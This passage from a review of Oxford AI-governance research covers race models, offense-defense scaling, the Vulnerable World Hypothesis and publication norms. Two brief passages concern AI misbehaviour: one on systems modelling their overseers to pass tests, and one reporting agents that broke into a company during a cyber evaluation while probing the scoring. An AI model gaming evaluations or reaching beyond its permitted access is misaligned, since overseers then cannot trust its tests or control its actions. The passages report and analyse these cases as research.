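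The theory of impact is also difficult to test. Dafoe did not derive the 80 per cent figure from data. If most of the benefit lies in people's readiness for a future decision, a funder can learn little from a weak publication record about whether a group has failed. The theory suited a group whose main funder already valued training people. The nuclear case only partly supports it. Leading scientists helped to write the American proposals in 1946, but the attempt at international control still failed.

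### Policy for superintelligence without an agreed goal

People who disagree about politics will also disagree about what superintelligent AI should be for. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn looked for advice that would be useful in spite of this. They wrote a first version in 2016, and the final text appeared as a book chapter, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. Their argument has three steps:

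1. Superintelligent AI would create circumstances unlike those of ordinary policy.
2. In these circumstances, certain considerations matter more than usual, according to many different moral and political views.
3. People who hold any of those views should therefore give these considerations more weight when they think about long-term AI policy.

In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political or moral starting position, and the arrow shows which way the special circumstances should push it. For example, a supporter of low taxes and a supporter of a large welfare state might both move towards sharing the gains from superintelligence more widely, though they would still end up with different positions.

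Bostrom and colleagues grouped these considerations, which they called desiderata, under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency includes making progress quickly, keeping AI safe and avoiding turbulence. Allocation is about who benefits. Population concerns the creation of new minds, including digital ones that might have their own interests. Process covers the qualities decision-makers would need, such as wisdom, speed and a willingness to reason from first principles.

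Special circumstances can change the advice on distributing wealth. Before anyone has built superintelligence, nobody knows who will own the wealth it creates. People also care less about distant gains than immediate ones, and an extra million means less to someone who already has a billion. It may therefore be easier to get people to promise now to share extreme future wealth than to get that promise once the owners are known.

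The argument is valid if the second premise holds for the views in question, but it supports only a direction of change. Bostrom and colleagues did not say how far anyone should move in that direction, which matters when desiderata conflict, as quick progress may conflict with avoiding turbulence. In the research agenda, Dafoe identified a similar tension between security, which may require strong central control, and the freedom of people and states to make their own choices.

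In *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn repeatedly said that their list of desiderata was incomplete, but did not say how much they thought was missing or why it was worth making a list so early. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, they said that they wanted to start a discussion among states, companies, investors and others. This explains the list's purpose, but readers still cannot tell whether it omits an important consideration.

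### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

One item on the list, "conditional stabilization", is the ability to halt or control dangerous technological development if necessary. In slides about openness in AI research, Bostrom (2017) connected this ability with an idea he called the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. He gave the full argument in a 2019 article of that name in *Global Policy*. The article concerns technology in general, with AI as only one possible source of danger.

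Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nuclear weapons, for example, require materials that are difficult to produce. If anyone could have made a bomb at home from common materials, civilisation might not have survived the discovery. Physicists could not have known in advance that bombs would be so hard to make.

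Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states have only a limited ability to stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too.

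He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people can cause mass destruction, and some of them want to | Nuclear weapons that anyone could make |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so | An arms race in which striking first is safe |
| 2b | Many people each do a little harm for their own benefit | Much more severe global warming |
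| 0 | People cause devastation without knowing the risk | A physics experiment with a hidden danger |

Bostrom considers four remedies. Stopping technological development would be very harmful and hard to achieve, and changing human motives so thoroughly that nobody is dangerous seems almost impossible. That leaves preventive policing strong enough to stop individuals before they act, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. As an extreme illustration of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while computers and human monitors check for dangerous activity.

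Surveillance and global governance could be worse than the danger they are meant to prevent. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan had already argued that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past dictatorships because there would be no freer rivals to compare it with. Dafoe's agenda also treats robust totalitarianism as a catastrophe in its own right. Bostrom acknowledged that surveillance and global governance could help tyrants, and presented his argument as one reason to develop these powers, to be weighed against the reasons not to. The disagreement is therefore about how likely each danger is relative to the other, and neither he nor Caplan had good data on that.

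The urn metaphor is also misleading in some ways, because societies choose which research to fund and one invention can protect people from another. Bostrom allowed for this by recommending that people try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. But this works only if the protection arrives in time and reaches everyone who needs it, so he still saw a case for stronger institutions.

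There is also no obvious way to test the hypothesis. Bostrom gives no date by which a black ball should appear, and a long period of survival could mean either that the urn contains none or that humanity has been lucky. He claimed only that nobody has grounds for confidence that the hypothesis is false. That may justify studying how to detect dangerous technologies and restrain their users, but it is much weaker support for giving a government unusual powers now.

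### Garfinkel's criticism from inside the group

Garfinkel applied a similar test to the arguments for expecting disaster from superintelligent AI. In a 2020 podcast interview, he criticised their vague concepts and simple thought experiments, concentrating on the versions that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had popularised.

He also questioned the assumption that researchers would go quickly from fairly limited systems to one far more capable than people. If progress is gradual, developers will see weaker versions of the same faults first and can learn to correct them.

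He also questioned what follows from the orthogonality thesis. It may be possible to combine great intelligence with almost any goal, but this doesn't show that engineers are likely to produce a harmful combination. They usually develop a system's abilities and its behaviour together. A cleaning robot that destroys the furniture is not yet good at cleaning, so its makers would have a reason to keep working on it. The instrumental convergence thesis has a similar gap, because engineers do not choose goals at random, even if most imaginable goals would lead a machine to seek power.

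Some of Garfinkel's criticisms have good replies. Dafoe noted in the research agenda that tests may fail because a capable system could model its overseers and learn to satisfy the test. Developers would then see good behaviour without having produced the right goals. Gradual progress gives people time to correct faults, but they may not use it, especially under competitive pressure. Garfinkel was also mainly criticising older arguments. He said that newer ones existed, though many had received little detailed scrutiny.

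His criticism weakens some of the group's work more than the rest. The chapter on policy desiderata assumes superintelligence, so it is less relevant if superintelligence is distant or easy to control. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of nuclear instability requires only better analysis of sensor data. By 2020 Dafoe himself was writing that critics often said the superintelligence view made overly strong assumptions, and that other kinds of AI could also create extreme risks.

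### The agenda's questions in 2026

Dafoe's agenda shows which questions matter if its premises are correct. Events have since made some of those questions more pressing without confirming the guesses that came with them.

Dafoe's opening scenario is no longer remote. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. Anthropic reported in the same month that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this work, so the ratings are weak evidence of the exact share. Still, companies now have to decide how to handle two of the capabilities Dafoe listed, cyber-operations and AI research.

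Real cases also support the concern that systems might learn to satisfy their tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The research organisation METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked (METR, August 2026). This is better evidence of how machines behave under testing than a thought experiment is, though it does not show that such agents would try to take power.

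Developers used text from the internet to train language models with a wide range of abilities, much as Dafoe's idea of a data overhang suggested. He was less accurate about AI advisers for individual citizens, which he expected to arrive relatively late, when machines were close to general intelligence. Companies were offering chatbots that could discuss politics with anyone by the end of 2022.

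His questions about cooperation between states have changed least. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. That month six American technology companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither arrangement creates an international body that can check what developers are doing or enforce limits on them.

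## Formal models: races between developers and the offense-defense balance

Dafoe asked in his agenda whether a race to build AI is more dangerous when the leader has only a small margin. FHI researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already given a mathematical answer in *Racing to the Precipice*, which calculated how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. FHI issued the paper as a technical report in October 2013, before any of Open Philanthropy's grants, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined whether attackers or defenders gain when both have more to spend in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*

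### A race in which safety costs speed

In the race model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

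A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score. That point seldom changes the result if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it almost always determines the winner if they range from 0 to 0.1.

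Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, and Team A has a capability of 1.5 while Team B has 1.1.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, both teams face the same calculation. Lowering safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e. The cost is the extra risk ε, which matters only if the team wins, and it does so with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

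s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if this is more than 1.

In the example this gives 2/(1 × 2) = 1. Both teams take every precaution, A wins, and there is no risk of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium is s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the divisor is 2, so A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and B chooses 0.55. A wins with a score of 0.75 to B's 0.55, and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. Weaker teams take more risk because they are less likely to win without it.

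If all information is public, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. Suppose A chose a safety level of 0.7, for a score of 0.8. B could then win with a safety level just below 0.3, and it would prefer the resulting chance of success, almost 30 per cent, to A's victory. A therefore cuts its safety level to 0.4, which raises the risk of disaster to 60 per cent. B could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. In general, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability.

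More information makes some races safer. If B's capability were only 0.3, A would lead by 1.2 and could choose complete safety once both teams knew this. If A knew only its own capability, it would still take a 25 per cent risk. The overall effect depends on how often races are close. The table gives the risk of disaster calculated from the model's formulas, averaged over all possible capabilities.

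| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, knowing nothing about any team's capability is never more dangerous than knowing something. Less enmity and a greater weight on capability reduce the risk. But if enmity is low and capability counts for little, teams that also know their rivals' capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own, as the last row shows.

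Adding teams usually increases the risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. This is because only weak teams gamble in that situation, and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between teams, encouraging them to merge, and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Their result about information also suggests keeping capabilities secret in some circumstances, but they recognised that secrecy can destroy the trust that teams need for an agreement.

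They thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That description no longer fits well, because developers can read published test scores for one another's systems. This puts them closer to the case where everyone knows everything, although they can learn little from scores for released systems about what a rival is still training.

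### The assumptions that produce the danger

The model's most important assumption is that every precaution slows a team down. The objection that companies can compete on safety applies here too. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper in which Armstrong took part, a commenter argued that developers would need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. To the extent that this is true, the model exaggerates how much speed a team gains by cutting safety.

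The models also differ in who bears the harm from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm in the model receives 0 after a disaster, so the harm falls equally on all of them. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that only the developer who ignores safety bears the risk. In that model, a race takes W rounds. Safe developers incur a cost c and advance at speed 1, while unsafe developers avoid the cost and advance faster. Varying W shows how behaviour changes when the goal is near or far away, which a model where developers choose a safety level only once cannot show.

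Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. They added luck, using a parameter m that they called decisiveness. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and two states i and j compete, then

probability that i wins = exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)].

If one state is ahead by 0.2, it wins about 55 per cent of the time at m = 1 and about 98 per cent at m = 20. When m is low, a state therefore gains little by giving up some safety, and both states tend to remain careful.

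This reverses part of the 2013 result. When decisiveness and enmity are high, openness about capabilities can still be more dangerous than each state knowing only its own. When decisiveness is lower, openness is safer, because close rivals have less reason to compete over a small lead, while states that discover a wide gap still ease off. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustration, the safer of the two conditions changed at m = 6. Total ignorance remained at least as safe as private knowledge.

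They also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Each state then controls only part of the total risk but bears the full burden of its own caution, so it takes less care.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give show how the mechanism could work, but they are weak tests of it. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. South Africa developed nuclear weapons secretly and did not provoke a similar race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, and they acknowledged that decisiveness is difficult to measure. The Sputnik case is also better evidence that a visible rival makes a government hurry than that it makes one give up safety.

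*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Dafoe, gives states the further option of waiting until they know how to use a technology more safely. If hostility is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, that state uses a risky version only if it catches up. If hostility is high and the lagging state is only slightly behind, it cuts corners on safety for a chance to win, and the risk falls if it draws level. An even race can therefore be safer than one with a small gap, contrary to the simple rule from 2013 that a smaller lead means more danger.

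The same model shows how safety research could backfire. If a dangerous technology becomes somewhat safer, states that had avoided it may decide to use it, which can cancel some or all of the benefit of the research.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that losing ground led people to develop less safely. This supports part of the mechanism in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, but an idealised experiment can't show how a company's board or a government would behave with far more at stake.

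### When competitors could stop

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot leave the race. Later models reach different conclusions about what would happen if they could. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which players race because they fear coming second, however large the shared catastrophe would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that uncertainty about the technology could make a moratorium on superintelligence attractive to self-interested countries. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that would stop if their rivals did but cannot monitor them perfectly, so each may keep going in the hope that the others will give up.

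In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) considered a pact to avoid the race, in which a leader shares some discoveries and a follower gives up one kind of technology in return. Each side has its own reasons to keep the pact, so it needs no outside enforcer. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is within certain limits.

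These models reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions, and without data nobody can tell which of them fits real companies and governments. A model can still refute a general rule by providing a consistent example in which the rule fails. The 2013 paper provides a counterexample to the belief that more information always makes competitors safer, and Emery-Xu and colleagues provide one to the belief that it always makes them less safe.

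### The objection to calling it a race

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, whom Armstrong and colleagues thanked for discussing their model, later co-wrote *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), which distinguished the risks of a real race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that either might encourage developers to neglect safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

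Roff (2019) objected in *The frame problem* that "arms race" misdescribes the competition between countries. AI is often only one tool within a larger system, so she wanted people to discuss "AI +" whatever else the system includes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), which published her article, pointed out that AI is many technologies and that most of their uses are probably not military.

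This objection applies more strongly to some uses of the race model than to the model itself. If countries are competing in thousands of separate applications, there is no obvious finishing line and no single prize. Armstrong and colleagues used the term "arms race", but they said the model was meant especially for competitions in which whoever finishes first gains a large advantage. Their results therefore depend on that advantage, and anyone who applies them to current rivalry between states has to show that it exists.

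The modellers can accept most of the critics' argument that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. In the 2013 model, a message that made two teams see each other as enemies would raise e. With μ = 2 and public information, an increase in e from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 23 to 42 per cent. A false belief that a rival is close could have a similar effect. CNAS (2021), from the American think tank the Center for a New American Security, rejected the arms-race label but likewise warned that countries that think they are racing could cut corners on testing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh when explaining why races deserve study.

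But this reply doesn't show that publishing such models is harmless. A paper on how to make races safer might also persuade officials that a race is unavoidable, and the mathematics can't rule that out. GovAI researchers later tested messages about an AI race on the American public, but that evidence is about voters, not the officials who decide.

It also helps to separate predictions from advice. A model may show that each government has an incentive to race even though all of them would do better if they stopped. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing creates severe problems even for a government that cares only about its own national interest.

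### What happens when attackers and defenders both invest more

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Analysts often express it as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who spends $1 million, for example, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that using a single ratio implies that $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million of defense. They asked how the balance scales, that is, how it changes as the amounts grow.

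Garfinkel and Dafoe model the attacker's expected success as E[S] = F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. If both sides always invest equal amounts, scaling is offensive when the attacker does better as investment grows, and defensive when the attacker does worse. Their main result is that some conflicts have "OD-scaling", in which growth helps attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels.

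Doubling a defender's spending can much more than double the protection. For example, a wall along half a border is almost useless against an army that can march around it, but a wall along the whole border may be very useful.

In the invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender does not know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker sends M, the most force it can usefully concentrate at one point, to as many points as possible. To break through at a point, it needs B times the defender's force there, and whatever force remains after losses gets through.

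Suppose there are 10 points, M = 1 and B = 2. With 2 units of force on each side, the defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker puts 1 unit at each of two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units through. The same calculation gives these results:

| Forces on each side | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force that breaks through | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

At 5 units, the defender has 0.5 units at every point. The attacker would need more than 1 unit at some point to get through, but it cannot usefully concentrate that much.

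Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrated the model with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies used deception to make Germany spread its forces over many possible landing sites, while congestion on one beach suggested that the Allies were close to the limit of how many troops they could usefully concentrate in one place. Much larger armies on both sides might have let Germany defend every plausible site. Because this counterfactual is a guess, it is more useful for explaining the mechanism than as evidence for it. An earlier and much more complex model of ground combat, with several dozen parameters, had produced the same general pattern.

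### Software vulnerabilities

The software model is simpler. A system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, at random and independently, up to a maximum of N each. The attacker can use a vulnerability only if the defender has not found it. Such a flaw, unknown to the software's developers and users, is called a zero day. Since a proportion (N − D)/N of the flaws escapes the defender, the attacker can expect

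E[S] = A × (N − D)/N.

With 10 vulnerabilities, equal effort gives these results:

| Vulnerabilities each side finds | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected zero days for the attacker | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

At first, each side mostly finds flaws that the other has missed, which benefits the attacker. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so few are left to exploit.

The effort an attack requires follows the same pattern. To expect one zero day, an attacker must find 2 of the 10 flaws if the defender has found 5, but all 10 if the defender has found 9.

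The pattern appears if four conditions hold. Full protection of a point must stop an attack there, and the defender must eventually be able to protect every point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps in the defender's coverage. Overall success must depend on success at one or more points.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that defenders can cover everything. If each missile has an 80 per cent chance of being intercepted and would otherwise hit, 10 attacking missiles against 10 interceptors produce 2 hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20. Adding interceptors cannot easily provide complete coverage, because they would interfere with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought drones might do better, since drones can hover and coordinate, but were far from certain.

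They did not claim that a shift towards defenders would make war less likely. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later model by Trager, Dafoe and a co-author, supports this caution. States in that model do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because deterrence is then expensive and wars are large. A move away from extreme offensive advantage could therefore make states worse off before making them better off.

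### AI in cyber attack and defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that AI would act like an increase in both attackers' and defenders' investment, by letting each side find more vulnerabilities with the same effort. On its own, this would favour attackers first and defenders later. They also expected similar automated tools to find similar vulnerabilities, which would help defenders throughout. If both sides found the same vulnerabilities, the attacker would have no zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore concluded that the short-term effect was ambiguous.

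Two of the model's assumptions now look especially doubtful: that both sides gain equally from better tools, and that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. If an attacker with AI finds 8 of 10 flaws while such an organisation finds 2, the formula gives 6.4 zero days, compared with 1.6 if both find 8. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that AI agents can make many neglected systems worth attacking for the first time.

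The gap between finding and fixing can matter just as much. If each side finds 8 of 10 flaws but the defender repairs only 4, the attacker can expect 4.8 usable flaws, compared with 1.6 if the defender repaired all 8. Figures from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with AI, suggest that this gap is a real problem. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* traces 23,019 finds through to 88 published advisories and highlights 1,006 vulnerabilities not yet patched and the large amount of human work required. These numbers describe different stages of one programme, so they do not give a repair rate for software in general, but they show that discovery can become much faster than review and repair.

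Tests of AI agents are more favourable to defenders. Stanford AI Lab gave five agents tasks based on real bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 90 per cent at patching and 32.5 per cent at exploitation, while Claude Code scored 87.5 and 57.5 per cent. The other three agents were more balanced. But the patching score only measures repairs to vulnerabilities chosen for the test, whereas a defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model wins by covering nearly all vulnerabilities, including those nobody has pointed out.

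Checking a defence is also harder than checking an attack. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, notes that a successful exploit shows the attack works, while no equally easy test can confirm that a defence holds. He writes for a commercial analyst firm and relies more on argument than measurement, but he gives a plausible reason why AI might improve attacks sooner than defences.

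*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists many other differences that do not fit into A and D. Attackers choose their targets and timing, while defenders have to keep systems reliable and deal with more bureaucracy. But attacks take time, may have to get through several defences and can provoke retaliation.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with an early period that favours attackers, especially against organisations that patch slowly, but it does not show that defenders will gain later. Defenders will gain only if they find and repair flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model assumes that no new flaws appear. A direct test would need data over time on how many flaws each side finds, how many both find, and how quickly defenders repair them. Even the overall balance has been hard to measure. The security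 expert Bruce Schneier admits in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, on Schneier on Security, that he could only ever give a "hand-wavy" answer about who was winning, and he welcomes a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain as the first set of metrics for defenders as a whole.

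## Publishing AI research: theory, an expert report and the GPT-2 case

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software vulnerabilities does not explain why attackers and defenders find as many flaws as they do. The numbers depend partly on what researchers publish, because both sides can read the same papers and download the same code. From 2016, FHI researchers repeatedly asked whether openness in AI research makes the world safer. They also studied publication norms, the shared expectations about which research, code and models to release, when and to whom. At first they had only theory and expert opinion to draw on. In 2019 they gained a real case to study when OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2.

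### What to share, and when

The earliest of these works, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, appeared as an FHI technical report in 2016 and in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. But he pointed out that openness involves many separate choices, since a laboratory can publish its safety methods and keep its code secret, or the reverse.

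Bostrom expected more openness to do a little good in the short run. Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, so giving it away lets more people benefit, though by then researchers already published most of their work. Over a longer period, a rule that forced companies to be open might reduce their investment in research, because rivals could copy each new idea. Some incentives would remain, since an inventor would still have a head start and talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom could not tell whether such a rule would speed up progress or slow it down. He thought a single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed it up, and that faster progress would probably be good in the near term.

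His long-run analysis is less favourable. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of a system works. A developer with a year's lead can wait for it and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival go first. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled this danger of a close race in 2013.

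Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom doubted that many competing AI systems would hold one another in check, as some people hoped, because laboratories that share code may also share its faults. He was also unsure whom openness would favour. Rich companies and governments gain influence if computing power is the main constraint, but if one last idea is missing, a small team could find it by building on everyone else's published work.

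His conclusions therefore depend on what a developer shares:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if they do not reveal too much else |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because they can build trust between rivals |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare better, but the race may intensify |
| Science, algorithms and source code | Good in the near term, potentially dangerous close to advanced AI |

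He drew no separate conclusion about sharing data. His argument implies that sharing it would bring competitors even closer together, because data is one of the few advantages left once they share algorithms.

Bostrom noticed a flaw in the plan of starting open and closing later to get the advantages of both periods. If a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI, which is one of the main reasons to want openness.

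The answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today could gain a lot from faster progress if superintelligence greatly extended lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care more about avoiding extinction than about speed. Bostrom called his analysis tentative, and he had no data on the size of any of these effects. His main contribution was to show that a general argument for or against openness combines questions with different answers.

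### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces deliberate misuse. They set aside the economic and scientific benefits of publishing, which might justify publication even when it makes misuse more likely.

Publishing research helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. Those who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. Who benefits also depends on what is published. A scientific insight is most useful to experts, while code helps less skilled people. Trained weights, the numbers a model has learned, help anyone who cannot afford to train the model themselves.

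Publication helps defenders more when it tells them something new and when more people then look for a remedy. An effective remedy also has to exist and reach everyone at a reasonable cost.

Disclosing software flaws does well on these tests. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can spread it. Other people would probably have found the flaw anyway. Security researchers therefore have good reasons to warn the software's maker first and publish later. Locks, however, can't be fixed by sending out a patch. When a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, locksmiths called him irresponsible.

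Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse often resembles the lock problem, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. By 2019, criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. A laboratory that has built a similar voice-copying system could use Shevlane and Dafoe's framework when deciding what to publish.

Few telephone fraudsters could invent such a system, so they probably would not have it without the laboratory's help. Most could not use a technical paper, but many could use a finished program, so releasing the program would help them far more. The warning would help defenders somewhat, though mostly the first time, since the misuse is obvious once people know that machines can copy voices. Every company and family would have to adopt remedies such as calling the executive back on a known number. Software that detects fake voices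 might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real voices. The framework therefore supports warning the public and perhaps publishing the science, but counts against releasing an easy-to-use tool.

Other cases could turn out differently. The framework has no weights for its factors, so two careful people could disagree about the same paper. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded only tentatively that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

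Their treatment of competition is also open to question. Researchers often say that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe told them to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This stops every laboratory from using the others as an excuse to publish. But if the others publish anyway, a laboratory that follows the advice gives up the benefits of publication and prevents little harm.

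### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report that Dafoe co-wrote, was more supportive of borrowing from computer security. It recommended bringing best practices from such fields into AI "where applicable".

The report began with a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, led by Brundage and by Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to the participants and further experts.

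The final report has 26 authors, seven of whom listed FHI as an affiliation. Others worked at OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the security company Endgame and several universities, and one at Open Philanthropy. Their expertise was broad, but many already studied risks from AI, so their agreement that the risks were serious is not strong independent evidence. They also acknowledged that they still disagreed about many things.

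*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would change security threats in three ways. Existing attacks would become cheaper and more common. For example, a fraudster could send personal messages to thousands of people, instead of having to choose between sending them all a crude message and carefully researching one victim. New attacks would become possible, such as controlling every drone in a large swarm or altering a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Typical attacks would also become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace, and would more often exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

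The report applied these ideas to three areas of security, with a fictional scenario for each:

- **Digital:** an administrator opens a brochure for model trains, chosen by software that has studied her interests, and its hidden malware steals her password.
- **Physical:** a cleaning robot enters a ministry, works normally until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes.
- **Political:** police stop a man before a protest because a computer system has classified him as a threat.

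Brundage and colleagues recommended borrowing best practices, having policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and bringing more kinds of people into the discussion. They also asked AI researchers to consider misuse when choosing projects and to warn the people affected when harm was foreseeable.

On openness, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed topics for study rather than rules. These included assessing risks before publication, sharing some results only with trusted groups, and "central access", in which customers use a model on the provider's computers without receiving its code. The report warned that companies should not use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

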